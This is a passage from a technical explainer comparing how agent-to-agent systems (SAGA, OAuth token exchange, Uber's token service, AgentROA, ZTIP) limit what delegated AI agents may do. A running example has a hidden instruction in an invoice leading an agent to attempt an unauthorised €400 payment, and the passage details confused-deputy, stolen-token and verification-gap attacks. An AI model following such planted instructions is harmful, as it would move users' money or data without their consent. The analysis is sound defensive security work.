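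To block an agent, the owner changes the contact policy, and the Provider stops issuing keys to that agent. Syros and colleagues write that removing a caller from the contact list also stops it from using its existing token. But the check in step 5 does not involve the Provider, so unless B learns of the change in some other way, the old token would seem to keep working until it expires or reaches its request limit.

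### How SAGA performed

Syros and colleagues implemented eight attacks for the April 2025 version of the paper. Seven failed at the intended step. In these, the attacker:

- had no valid certificate;
- had no key or token;
- presented an expired or used-up token;
- presented another agent's signature from the Provider;
- presented a token that belonged to another agent;
- was not in the contact policy;
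- tried to register new agents without a human.

In the remaining attack, a malicious agent had a valid token, and its requests got through until the token expired or reached its limit. These tests show that the software follows the protocol, but they assume that TLS, the cryptography and the check for a human work.

The researchers also had pairs of agents schedule a meeting, compile an expense report and write a blog post. They then estimated how long each task would take with one agent in Asia, the other in Europe and the Provider in the western United States, at ten requests per token. They took the network delays from recorded round-trip times, not from a live run across three continents.

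| Task | Time without SAGA | Time SAGA adds | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling a meeting | 50.8 s | 0.165 s | 0.3% |
| Expense report | 28.2 s | 0.165 s | 0.6% |
| Blog post | 364.9 s | 0.165 s | 0.05% |

(Syros and colleagues attach their headline figure of "less than 0.6%" to the meeting task, but by their own timings it fits the expense report.)

Their formula for the added time is

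(round trip to the Provider + 7 ms) × ⌈m / Q⌉,

where *m* is the number of requests, *Q* is the number each token allows, and the brackets mean rounding up. The 7 milliseconds are for cryptography. The 0.165 seconds in the table correspond to one trip to the Provider. Even ten trips would add only 1.65 seconds, because the language models take up nearly all the time. An owner who wants much shorter-lived tokens can therefore afford them.

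All three tasks succeeded, but the evidence that SAGA does not interfere with agents' work is weaker than the timing evidence. For example, the blog post task counted as a success if the agents saved the post under the expected file name.

### Permission to make contact and permission for a request

Zhou and Zhang note that SAGA distinguishes permission to contact an agent from authorization of the requests that follow. It controls contact in detail but has much less control over what the caller requests. Syros and colleagues describe the token as scoped to a specific task, and the two agents discard it when they consider the task complete. But none of the token's five items specifies a task or an action.

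In the expense-report test, one agent asked the other to search its owner's inbox for expenses from a conference trip. The same token would also have admitted a request for the owner's medical letters, because B checks who is calling and how often, but not what they ask for. Only the receiving agent's own judgement, or a separate limit on its tools, could have stopped that request.

Pilot has the same gap. Its draft reserves a list of permitted ports for each network, which could one day allow, for instance, file transfers but not task submissions. The list still would not distinguish a request to total invoices from a request to pay one.

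This is a limit of SAGA's scope, not a flaw in its cryptography, and Syros and colleagues recommend combining SAGA with defences against prompt injection. But a contact policy would not protect Alice's money, because F's owner may have good reason to let B call 150 times and the €400 payment needs only one call.

### When an accepted agent forwards a request

Consent between pairs of agents is even weaker when an accepted agent acts for someone else. Suppose an outside agent, C, may contact B but not F. In one of the attacks that failed, C steals B's token and presents it to F, but F rejects it because the token contains B's key.

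C can instead ask B to make the request. B then contacts F with its own valid token, and F sees only B. SAGA correctly enforces the policies between C and B and between B and F, but C still gets something from F that F's owner never agreed to give C. This is the confused deputy problem again, with B in the role of the compiler.

The token cannot include C's name or any limit on what B may do on C's behalf, so SAGA's pairwise control does not carry authority over several hops. F's owner also cannot revoke access only for requests that come from C. Blocking B would stop those requests, but it would also cut off everyone B legitimately serves.

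If B had shared its private keys with C, F could not tell C from B. Syros and colleagues accept this case because C would gain no more than B's access. That is reassuring if B's access is narrow, but F's owner granted that access with B in mind.

Syros and colleagues argue that interaction quotas, together with blocking, can keep malicious instructions from spreading widely among agents. This helps against attacks that need many messages but does little to stop one that needs only a single payment.

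Alice's case is even harder for these designs because the hidden instruction arrives in an invoice that B has permission to read, so no contact policy applies to it.

### Promise theory and acceptance at every step

If consent at the two ends cannot control what happens in between, one option is to ask the intermediaries for consent too. Promise theory gives a reason to do this even when no one is malicious. Mark Burgess proposed the theory in 2004 to describe CFEngine, software that keeps large numbers of computers in a desired state without commanding each one remotely. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) applies it to people, machines and AI agents.

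Its basic rule is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." An agent here is anything that outside influence cannot fully control. Cooperation between two agents therefore takes two promises. One agent promises to do something (+b), and the other promises to accept it (−b). If the promises differ, only their overlap takes effect. For example, if F offers invoices and payments but B promises to accept only invoices, they cooperate only on invoices.

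Burgess calls a request without prior acceptance an imposition. He compares it to throwing someone a ball without arranging it first. The receiver may not notice and has no obligation to catch it.

When a courier is the intermediary between a bookseller and a customer, the bookseller cannot promise that the customer will receive a book, because the courier controls the delivery. The bookseller can promise to hand over the book and to use the courier. The courier must promise to accept the book from the bookseller and deliver it to the customer. The customer must accept both the bookseller's promise and the courier's. If the courier has promised nothing, the bookseller's assurance to the customer has no basis.

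The same reasoning applies to agents. A can promise Alice that it will pass her job to B, but not that B will do the job or that G will forward the call. The chain is reliable only if A, B and G each agree to their own part. This seems right, and the end-to-end designs implicitly rely on it in part, since Pilot's agents need the beacon to keep relaying packets.

Burgess's argument supports asking intermediaries whether they will cooperate, but not relying on them to decide what the user authorized. An intermediary can promise to accept and forward a request without having to judge whether Alice wanted the payment. G could promise to forward every well-formed call and keep that promise while the €400 leaves the account.

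Another part of the theory supports control at the ends. Under Burgess's Downstream Principle, the receiver of an offer has the final power over the outcome because it can always reject or alter what arrives. SAGA similarly enforces its policy on behalf of the receiving agent.

### The cost of asking every intermediary

Burgess finds that fully promised delivery through a chain has an overhead that grows with the square of the number of intermediaries. If only neighbours make promises to each other, the sender hears about distant intermediaries only through nearer ones. With three couriers in a row, the first could misreport what the second had promised, and the bookseller would not know.

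To close this gap completely, every party must promise every other party to play its part. With N intermediaries and two ends, there are (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 pairs of parties: 3 pairs with one intermediary, 10 with three, and 66 with ten. The number of proofs in ICING grows the same way, but agents cannot compress a negotiation about what a task involves the way ICING compresses its proofs.

These negotiations also take time, and both sides may misunderstand the terms. A SAGA token check takes a fraction of a millisecond, but a single exchange between two language models may take several seconds. Agents that negotiate anew for each task could spend more time negotiating than working.

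Burgess observes that people often choose to trust each other because tracking and checking everything takes too much work. Standing agreements also reduce this work, because the parties negotiate once and then reuse the terms. A carrier in ICING does much the same when it sells a block of tags.

### Policies within an organisation, promises between organisations

Much of this negotiation is unnecessary if one organisation controls the whole chain. The organisation can record what A delegated to B and have its own policy engine compare every call with that record. It can then stop B from exceeding the limits, so B does not have to promise to stay within them.

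If B belongs to an outside bookkeeping firm, Alice's company no longer controls the software that decides what B may do, so it needs some assurance about how that software will behave. The firm could publish a signed promise that B will refuse any payment above the limit in its instructions. The firm should derive this promise from a policy that B's software enforces, and should specify what information the policy needs, such as the limit, the currency and the total spent so far.

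Alice's company would then compare the promise with its record of past dealings with the firm. If satisfied, it would issue B a signed credential that specifies the permitted action, the limit and an expiry time. B's policy engine would check each call against the credential, which F could also examine. Afterwards, the company would compare the outcome with the promise and use the result when deciding whether to delegate to the firm again.

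In this arrangement, policies set firm limits within each organisation, while promises let organisations coordinate with each other. It needs no central authority on reputation, and two companies with different experiences may reasonably judge the same firm differently. SAGA offers a narrower solution, a single Provider that both sides trust. Syros and colleagues say that SAGA could support several Providers, but nobody has yet designed the protocols to connect them.

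A signed promise proves who made it, but not that the policy behind it exists or works. Reputation helps only after someone has observed the firm's behaviour, so it doesn't help with a new firm. If F belongs to Alice's company, F can enforce the credential's limits whatever the bookkeeping firm's software does. If F belongs to the bookkeeping firm too, Alice's company has only the promise and whatever remedy its contract provides.

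## OAuth token exchange: a new token for every hop

A SAGA token shows the finance server, F, which agent is calling and how many requests it has left, but not whom the agent is working for or what it may do. OAuth 2.0 tokens can specify both. OAuth lets a program use someone's account without their password, and involves four parties. The resource owner is the account holder, such as Alice. The client is the program that requests access to the account, and the resource server is the service that hosts it. The authorization server, or token server, issues the tokens.

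The client sends Alice's browser to the token server, where she signs in and agrees to the access. The token server returns a short-lived code. The client exchanges this code for an access token, which it then sends with every request. The token's scope is a list of permissions, such as `invoices:read`. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them. The client may also receive a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking Alice again. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) adopts this procedure for agents and tool servers.

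### Standing access and the Drift theft

A refresh token lets a client keep its access after Alice has logged off and perhaps forgotten about it. She then depends on the client to protect the token.

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and can connect to their customer records in Salesforce. Its maker, Salesloft, stored the OAuth tokens for these connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's investigation into the theft of these tokens. From 8 August 2025 or earlier until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys that might give access to other systems. On 9 August they also used stolen tokens to read email in a very small number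 of Google Workspace accounts.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known data theft. In a notice that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). On 28 August, Google's investigators advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

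Google's team told reporters that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025). That figure is not a count of confirmed thefts, and the investigators' report does not include a number of victims. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* recounts that Salesloft later confirmed the intruders had been in its development platform between March and June, so they may have had the tokens for weeks before using them.

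The attackers did not need to trick the chat agent, because they had valid tokens for an application that Salesforce's customers had connected themselves. Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. Checking the tokens' audience would not have helped, because the tokens were meant for Salesforce. Shorter-lived access tokens would not have helped much either, because the attackers also had refresh tokens. A chat agent that answers visitors at night needs some access when no employee is present, but it probably doesn't need to be able to export a whole customer database.

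### How token exchange works

An agent that passes on a job could simply forward its own token, but then the next agent would have the same access. With token exchange, it trades the token for a new one made for the next hop. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the procedure in RFC 8693, a standards document of the IETF. The client sends the token server a request with these main fields:

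| Field | What it contains | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `subject_token` | A token for the person or program on whose behalf the client is asking | Yes |
| `actor_token` | A token for the party that will do the acting | No |
| `audience` or `resource` | The name or web address of the service where the client will use the new token | No |
| `scope` | The permissions the client wants | No |

The token server validates the tokens, applies its own policy and either returns a new token or refuses. The subject token may contain a `may_act` claim, which names a party that is allowed to act for the subject. The server can use this claim to decide whether to allow the exchange.

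If the client sends only a subject token, the result is impersonation. The new token names only Alice, so the service that receives it cannot tell the agent from her. If the client also sends an actor token and the server's policy allows it, the server can issue a token that names both Alice and the agent acting for her. Jones and colleagues call this delegation.

The server should also authenticate the client that makes the request, although the RFC leaves this to whoever runs the server. Without this check, anyone who stole one token could exchange it for tokens for other services.

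### Alice's tokens, hop by hop

Suppose Alice's company runs one token server and every party uses it. The tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are usually signed and contain named statements called claims. Alice signs in and asks agent A to total the unpaid invoices. Her request reaches A with this token:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.company.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "agent-a",
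  "scope": "invoices:read payments:create",
  "exp": 1791367200
}
```

The claims give the issuer, subject, audience, scope and expiry time, which is in seconds since the start of 1970. This token lasts an hour and lets A read invoices and make payments.

A wants to pass the job to agent B. It sends the token server Alice's token as the subject token and its own identity token as the actor token, names B as the audience, and requests only `invoices:read`. The server returns a token that lasts five minutes, which A sends to B with the job:

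```json
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.company.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "agent-b",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": 1791363905,
  "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
}
```

The `act` claim names the current actor, which is the party using the token on Alice's behalf. B exchanges this token for one it can use at the gateway, G:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.company.example",
  "sub": "alice",
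  "aud": "gateway-g",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": 1791363920,
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-b",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
  }
}
```

G then makes the last exchange and presents the result to F:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://tokens.company.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "aud": "finance-f",
  "scope": "invoices:read",
  "exp": 1791363921,
  "act": {
    "sub": "gateway-g",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-b",
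      "act": { "sub": "agent-a" }
    }
  }
}
```

The actors are nested, from the most recent on the outside to the earliest in the middle. The token shows F that G is acting for Alice, that the request came through A and B, and that only reading is allowed. If B follows the hidden instruction in the invoice and tries to pay the stranger €400, F refuses because the token lacks `payments:create`.

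ICING and SAGA would both have let this payment through. Token exchange blocked it, but only because A asked for less access than it had. If Alice had asked A to pay whatever was due, the last token would have needed `payments:create`, which doesn't restrict the payee, so the payment would have gone through. Each service defines its own scopes, so the company could create one for payments of up to €500, but this €400 payment would still be within the limit.

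### The token server does not have to narrow the scope

RFC 8693 does not require the token server to give the new token less authority than the subject token, which is the one the client submits for exchange. The new token's scope may even be broader. Jones and colleagues write that the new token "might be" more narrowly scoped, and they suggest using scope and short lifetimes to limit abuse. The client does not have to request a scope, but if it requests one and the server issues a different one, the server must tell the client.

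The RFC requires little of an exchange, as the two worked examples in its appendix show. In both, the new token has the same scope as the old one but lasts longer, by 50 minutes in one example and 59 in the other. An exchange can therefore prolong authority even when the permissions stay the same.

Suppose B, misled by the invoice, asks the token server for a token with `payments:create`. One server might refuse because B's current token allows only reading. Another might issue the token after checking only that Alice may make payments and that B may act for her. Both would comply with the RFC. Attenuation here depends on a policy that someone has to write and maintain, whereas some capability tokens enforce attenuation cryptographically, without a server.

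A single request can also cover more than its sender intended. If a client lists several scopes and several services, it requests every scope at every service. Suppose B wants to read invoices at F and save a report in a document store, so it requests `read` and `write` for both. B has then also requested permission to write at F. Jones and colleagues advise clients to keep their requests narrow, especially in the number of services they name.

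The Model Context Protocol has a procedure that may undo narrowing. When a token's scope is insufficient, the server should refuse the request and list the scopes it requires. A client acting for a user should then request a new token with those scopes added to the ones it requested before. This helps when Alice wants an action that needs the extra scopes, but a hidden instruction can trigger the same procedure. B would try to pay, F would reply that `payments:create` was missing, and B's software would request it. Whether the payment goes through then depends on the token server's policy, or on Alice if the server shows her a consent screen.

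### Why earlier actors do not count

Under the RFC, F may consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor when it makes an access decision. The token also contains the chain of earlier actors, but these are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions."

F may therefore consider that Alice is the subject and G is the current actor. It must not refuse the request because B appears further down the chain, even if the company has just learned that B is unreliable. The chain is still useful afterwards for finding out how a payment came about.

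This rule makes some sense because the token server and the next recipient each had a chance to reject every party in the chain when it was the current actor. The company can also block B at the token server, which will then refuse B's next exchange. The chain also records very little about each actor. Jones and colleagues exclude claims such as expiry time and audience from `act` because they would have no meaning there. F can see that A passed authority to B and B to G, but not how much authority each of them had, so it cannot check from this token alone whether anyone widened that authority along the way.

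But the rule prevents some reasonable policies. A bank might want to refuse any payment request that has passed through an agent outside the company, however trustworthy the last agent is. Under RFC 8693, the bank would have to rely on either a token server that applies the policy earlier or an extension to the standard.

### Why a server must not pass on another service's token

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol requires a server to check that each token it receives was issued for that server. Servers "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens." WorkOS (2026) describes this revision as current as of September.

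Suppose G is such a server but skips this check and accepts any token with the company's signature. Someone who has broken into Alice's calendar service finds a token there with her name on it and sends it to G. The signature is genuine and the token names Alice, so G becomes a confused deputy and uses its own connection to F to fetch her invoices. If G had checked the audience, it would have rejected the token because it was meant for the calendar service.

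Forwarding a token unchanged would also require F to accept tokens made for G, so anyone with such a token could call F directly and avoid G's checks. F could not tell whether a request came from G or another client. An attacker who controlled F could use any token that G forwarded to call G as Alice.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires G to call another service with a separate token issued by that service's token server. When clients request a token, they must also include a parameter naming the server they intend to call, even if the token server doesn't support that parameter. In that case, the request alone doesn't ensure that the token is limited to the named server.

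However, the protocol makes authorization optional, and the ten specifications its authorization rules are based on do not include token exchange. The protocol also does not specify how a server authenticates itself to the services behind it, as Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed authentication and authorization in Model Context Protocol* (2026) explains, and some servers use an API key from their settings. If G does that, it obeys the ban on forwarding tokens but may still be a confused deputy, because F receives only G's key.

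Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes another form of the problem, in which a proxy server connects many clients to an outside service under a single client ID. Once Alice has agreed to the proxy's access, a cookie in her browser may let the service skip asking for her consent next time. An attacker can register a malicious client with the proxy and use her earlier consent to obtain an authorization code. The protocol therefore requires the proxy to get Alice's consent for each newly registered client before sending her to the outside service.

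### Uber's token service

Uber exchanges tokens at every hop between its internal agents. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who asked one agent to look into an alert. A second agent found the alert was misconfigured, and a third proposed a code change to fix it. The code change showed only the third agent's name, so nobody could trace it to the engineer.

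In Uber's new system, an agent that wants to call another agent or a tool goes through these steps:

1. The workload, which is the running program that hosts the agent, gets a signed identity from SPIRE, software that issues identities to programs. This identifies the workload but not the particular agent in it.
2. Uber's software library sends the token service this identity, the agent's details, the token from the incoming request and the name of the next destination.
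3. The token service looks up the agent in a central registry to confirm that it may run on that workload. This stops one program from claiming to be another program's agent.
4. The service issues a token that lasts a few minutes and is valid only at that destination. It adds the agent to a list of everyone who has handled the request.

When the second agent calls a tool, the list contains the engineer and both agents. The call goes to a gateway, which verifies the token, checks whether the caller may use the tool, removes sensitive data if necessary and forwards the request. Uber requires these tool policies for systems it considers high risk.

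Mathew and colleagues describe the design as "conceptually based" on RFC 8693, but the design departs from the RFC's rule about earlier actors. Uber wants to be able to use the whole chain in its policies. This is easier within one company because the company controls both the service that writes the chain and the gateway that reads it.

Uber first considered routing calls between agents through an external proxy. It decided against this partly because most of its agents already used the same software library, so it could put the token exchange there. The engineers also found that an external proxy alone could not fully preserve the record of who had started a job. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that an agent may handle several jobs at once, and a proxy may not be able to match each outgoing request to the incoming request that led to it. The agent's own software can keep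 track of this.

The drawback is that every agent has to use the right software. Several of Uber's agents were older than the system, so the company had to find their calls to other agents and move them to the new client. Until it did, the chain could have gaps.

The example tokens that Mathew and colleagues show include an audience and a chain of actors, but no scope. The audience limits where an agent can use the token, and the gateway's policy limits what the agent can do there. In Alice's case, the token would show that the request came from her through A and B, but not that she had asked only for a total. The gateway could still stop the payment if the company had a rule against B using payment tools. Uber's engineers mention adding claims about the purpose of a request, but only as a future possibility.

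Thousands of Uber's agents use the system, so it works at scale. But the evidence is Uber's own account, which does not cover how well the system resists attacks or how often it wrongly refuses a request.

### Who accepts the request

Although every hop involves a new token, this is not per-hop acceptance in ICING's sense:

| Party | What it decides | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Token server | Whether to issue a token for the next hop | The old token, the actor's identity and the requested audience and scope |
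| A and B | Which scope to request and whom to call | The job and, in B's case, the invoices |
| G | Whether to let the call through, if it has a policy of its own | The token and the call |
| F | Whether to carry out the call | The token, the payee and the amount |

The token server and F make the access decisions. An intermediary can fail to forward a request, but forwarding it does not count as approving the action. A plain gateway may only relay the call. In Uber's design, the gateway also makes access decisions because the company has given it a policy.

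G and F again rely on the same evidence, so if the token server wrongly issues a payment token, neither can detect the mistake from the token.

In Alice's case, A may be best placed to choose the scope, because it has her actual words and makes its request before anyone opens the poisoned invoice. If A asks for too much, no later party can tell that she wanted only a total. A can also be misled later, since B's reply may repeat the hidden instruction and lead A to request a payment token. It would be safer to fix the scope when Alice makes her request and to require more than an agent's say-so to widen it.

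### Delay, outages and revocation

Exchanging tokens adds little delay. Mathew and colleagues report that 99% of exchanges took less than 40 milliseconds, and their graph of four days in spring 2026 stays mostly below 10 milliseconds. At 40 milliseconds per exchange, Alice's three exchanges would add about 0.12 seconds, and a job with 36 exchanges would take about 1.4 seconds longer. At 10 milliseconds, the 36 exchanges would add about 0.4 seconds. The language models would usually take far longer than this, as they did in SAGA's tests.

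Dependence on the token server is a more serious drawback. A SAGA agent needs the Provider only when it runs out of requests, while a design like Uber's uses the token server at every hop. If the server fails, agents can continue only until their current tokens expire. An attacker who controls the server can also issue tokens in anyone's name, much like an attacker who takes over Pilot's registry.

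Longer-lived tokens would keep agents working during an outage but make revocation slower. Under RFC 8693, exchanging a token normally leaves the old one valid and creates no lasting link between the two. If Alice withdraws A's access, the tokens that B and G have already obtained may keep working until they expire. The RFC provides no way to pass on the revocation, though the company can build one. With five-minute tokens, revocation might take up to five minutes, which is tolerable for reading invoices but too long for payments.

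Building the system also takes work. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* points out that most companies will never have an engineering organization like Uber's. Okta has an interest in saying this because it sells identity software, but a small company would probably have to buy such a system.

### Trust between organisations and the work at the IETF

Uber controls its agents, registry and token service. If B belongs to an outside bookkeeping firm, there may be two token servers, and Alice's company has to decide whether to trust the information the firm's server provides about B. RFC 8693 leaves these trust arrangements to the organisations involved. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that authorization decisions often depend on relationships across several organisations, and that these relationships need to be explicit and verifiable.

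Using several token servers also makes mix-up attacks possible, in which someone who controls one server gets a client to send it a code or token that came from another. Under the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, clients record which server they intend to use. If the response names a different one, the client must stop before it sends the code anywhere. Token servers only have to include their name if they have announced support for doing so, although the protocol's developers expect to make it mandatory.

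Two individual proposals, neither adopted by the IETF as a standard, aim to fill the gaps in RFC 8693. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds no consistent way to represent agents acting for users across the different kinds of OAuth token, and proposes one. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the RFC has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the actor chain across exchanges. It defines six profiles, including ones that disclose the full chain or only part of it. Companies may want partial disclosure because a full chain can reveal how they organise their work. The developers of ZTIP, a draft protocol for signed requests between agents, criticise token exchange more broadly.

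In *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho (2026) try to combine existing standards into a framework for agents. Their draft treats an agent as a workload, as Uber does, and requires it to have a unique identifier and short-lived credentials. It rejects fixed API keys as a form of agent identity. An agent must use OAuth to get authorization, and its access token must name the agent and, if it is acting for someone else, the user or system it acts for. These two names would show F that an agent was acting for Alice, but they would not record a longer chain. The draft is unfinished (its introduction is only a note to write one), and it expired on 22 August 2026.

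A gateway often ends one encrypted connection and starts another, so the receiving service cannot use the connection to identify the original agent. Kasselman and colleagues therefore also describe ways for the agent to prove its identity in the request itself, either by signing the request or by attaching a signed proof for that message. The proof can include a hash, a short fingerprint, of the access token. If the receiving service requires such a proof, someone who steals only the token cannot use it. This might have stopped the Drift attackers, but only if Salesloft had kept the signing keys out of their reach.

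## Signed requests between agents: two draft protocols and a four-party experiment

If agent B signs its request to the finance server, F, then F can verify that B sent the request and that nobody changed it on the way. But B's signature would be equally valid on a request to read an invoice or to pay €400 to the stranger, so it doesn't show whether Alice authorized the request. A genuine record of Alice's authority shows what she allowed but not who is presenting it, so someone who copied the record could attach it to their own request. F therefore has to authenticate the sender and also verify the authority that the request inherited from earlier hops.

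The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol gives agents from different developers a common way to describe what they can do, exchange messages and coordinate tasks. When A asks B for help and B then contacts F, B sends F a new A2A request. F can authenticate B as its direct caller, but this gives F no information about Alice or A. Designers can add the missing evidence through protocol extensions.

Two draft protocols from April 2026, AgentROA and ZTIP, have each agent sign what it delegates. Researchers in Norway built a related design on A2A and ran attacks against it.

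### AgentROA: an envelope, attestations and a gateway

AgentROA takes its name and main idea from Internet routing. Under the Border Gateway Protocol, a network that falsely announces someone else's addresses may attract their traffic. A Route Origin Authorization (ROA) helps prevent this. *A Profile for Route Origin Authorizations (ROAs)* (Snijders, Maddison and colleagues, 2024) defines a ROA as a signed object that lets others verify that the holder of a block of addresses has authorized a particular network to originate routes to it. Other networks can then ignore unauthorized announcements.

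Michalak (2026), in *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, applies this to the actions of AI agents, with three kinds of signed object:

- An envelope lists the tools an agent may use in a session. It also contains an expiry time, the number of further delegations allowed, a hash of the company's policy and, optionally, a spending limit. The company's policy engine signs it.
- An attestation records one delegation. It names the next agent, lists the tools that agent may use and contains a hash of the object before it. The delegating agent signs it.
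- A receipt records a decision to allow or refuse a call, with a hash of the call's inputs. The gateway that made the decision signs it.

Suppose A's envelope allows reading invoices and making payments. A signs an attestation that passes only the reading tool to B. When B makes a call, it presents both objects to the gateway, G, which verifies the signatures and hashes and checks that no hop has widened the scope:

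scope(n) ⊆ scope(n − 1).

Spending limits can also only decrease from one hop to the next. If the hidden text in the invoice leads B to try a payment, G refuses because the payment tool is not on B's list. As with token exchange, this protection depends on A having passed on less authority than it had.

The gateway has to run in a separate process, so that a compromised agent cannot interfere with its decisions, and it must save the receipt before it forwards an allowed call. But an agent may be able to reach a tool without going through the gateway. For example, a shell command would bypass a gateway that covers only Model Context Protocol servers. Michalak describes placements with wider coverage, including one at the exit from the company's network. He also suggests that sensitive systems, such as payments, refuse every agent request that arrives without a receipt. That would suit Alice's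 company well, because F would then reject any call that bypassed G.

The verification algorithm that every AgentROA gateway must implement takes the name of the requested tool as an input, but not the amount, so it compares spending limits only with each other. If A gives B the payment tool with a limit of €500, the algorithm would still permit a payment of €5,000. A hop that omits its limit also removes it for later hops. If A's attestation to B contains no limit, B could pass a limit of €10,000 to another agent, and the algorithm would have nothing to compare it with. The algorithm also does not check that the agent signing an attestation is the one named in the previous attestation. A developer could add these checks, but a gateway could follow the published algorithm without them.

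The routing analogy is also limited because an agent's permissions depend more on circumstances. The holder of an address block can decide in advance which network should announce it, and that choice rarely depends on circumstances. But whether an agent should pay an invoice depends on what its user wanted that day, and a list of permitted tools captures little of that.

### ZTIP: nested signatures around the user's request

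In AgentROA, the company's policy engine writes the first object in the chain. The Zero-Trust Intent Protocol (ZTIP) can begin with Alice herself. Miller (2026), in *Zero-Trust Intent Protocol (ZTIP)*, proposes that the user's software sign a structured statement of what the user wants. For Alice's request, the statement might be:

```json
{
  "action": "total",
  "scope": {
    "actions": ["read"],
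    "tools": ["invoices.read"]
  },
  "target": "unpaid invoices"
}
```

Fixed fields work better than a plain sentence because two programs might store the same sentence with different spacing and compute different hashes, and F could not reliably compare a sentence with a tool call. The fields also force Alice's software to settle any ambiguity before she signs.

A puts the signed statement inside a new layer, which names B as the recipient and may narrow the scope, and signs the result. B does the same for the next hop. The final recipient unwraps the layers and checks that:

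- every signature is valid and no layer has expired;
- the recipient named in each layer signed the next one;
- no layer has a wider scope than the one inside it;
- the innermost signature belongs to someone the recipient trusts to start such a request.

The rules for narrowing are more complete than AgentROA's algorithm. Lists may only shrink and numerical limits may only fall. A layer may not introduce a kind of permission that the previous layer lacked. If a layer omits a limit, the previous layer's limit still applies.

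Miller describes three differences between ZTIP and token exchange. Under RFC 8693, the token server's policy determines whether a new token is narrower, whereas any recipient of a ZTIP chain can check the narrowing for itself. ZTIP also preserves the signature of everyone who delegated, and it ties the access token to the user's original request by including a hash of the signed statement.

He writes that the service receiving an exchanged token typically can't see the chain behind it. This is slightly too strong, because the token can list the earlier actors, as Alice's last token did. But F has to trust the token server for the accuracy of that list. With ZTIP, F can see A's own signature and the scope A granted, so it would know whether A or B had made a mistake.

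However, each added layer makes the request larger and gives the recipient another signature to verify. In the compact format that ZTIP uses, each new layer re-encodes everything inside it, making that content about a third larger. With eight layers, the recommended maximum, Alice's statement would grow to about ten times its original size, since (4/3)⁸ ≈ 10.

### What binding a token to intent achieves

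The hash identifies the statement Alice signed, but it cannot detect a departure from her wishes. To detect one, the verifier compares the tool, the action and the kind of data in each call with the scope in the signed statement. In Miller's example, a user asks for a summary of her email, and a hidden instruction tells the agent to send a message. The verifier refuses the call because sending is not in the scope.

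An ordinary OAuth token limited to reading would have blocked the same call. ZTIP also uses Alice's signature to fix the limit before any agent has read a hostile invoice, and no agent can widen it afterwards.

Payments are harder. One of Miller's examples is close to what Alice would need if she wanted A to pay her suppliers. It permits one transfer a day of at most $500, and only to vendors on an approved list. The amount and vendor list are in a field called `constraints`, which is not part of the scope. The mandatory comparison covers only the tool, action and data, and verifiers must ignore constraints they do not recognise unless their own policy requires them to understand every constraint. If F did not recognise the vendor list, it could follow the protocol and still send €400 to the stranger. A company using ZTIP for payments would need to make F reject any statement with a constraint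 it cannot interpret.

The comparison also relies on correct labels. If someone registers a payment tool as a "read" action, every signature will still be valid and the payment will pass. Miller therefore recommends that verifiers take these labels from a trusted registry.

Alice's signature adds little if A writes the statement for her and she approves it without reading it. Asking her to sign every message would soon become unworkable, so the draft describes a setup where she signs a broad statement once per session and a trusted program signs narrower ones for each task. She then consents to each session rather than each action, which Miller advises against for financial transfers.

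ZTIP also shows Alice's statement to every party that verifies it. This hardly matters for a total of unpaid invoices, but a company may not want every gateway to see the details of a medical or legal request.

### Who should check the signatures

Signing at every hop resembles ICING's per-hop acceptance, but it does not require every intermediary to judge the request. *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues at Huawei (2026), compares three places to check a request but does not propose a protocol.

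If only the final service checks the request, it can't detect tampering unless the original evidence reaches it intact, and an attacker who finds another way in avoids the check altogether. Checking at every hop can stop a bad request earlier, but every hop then has to see and understand the request, and a malicious hop will not check itself honestly. Jiang and colleagues favour a combination in which the system captures the evidence where the request starts, carries it along the whole chain, and checks it whenever it crosses from one organisation to another and again at the final service. The system relies on the final check, with the earlier ones as an extra precaution.

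This seems right for Alice. Only software on her own device can tell whether she was present and agreed to something, so the evidence has to come from there. F controls the money, so F has to make the last check. G may usefully stop a bad call early, but F should not rely on G having done so.

Such evidence is still needed when every connection is encrypted, because B can change a message after receiving it and before sending it on.

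### The status of AgentROA and ZTIP

Both documents are individual Internet-Drafts, and the IETF has adopted neither. Michalak's AgentROA draft expired in October 2026, and the IETF lists it as archived. His company, Nivalto (2026), has disclosed a pending patent application related to the draft and declined to commit to licensing terms, which may discourage others from using it. ZTIP's draft has an expiry date of 29 October 2026.

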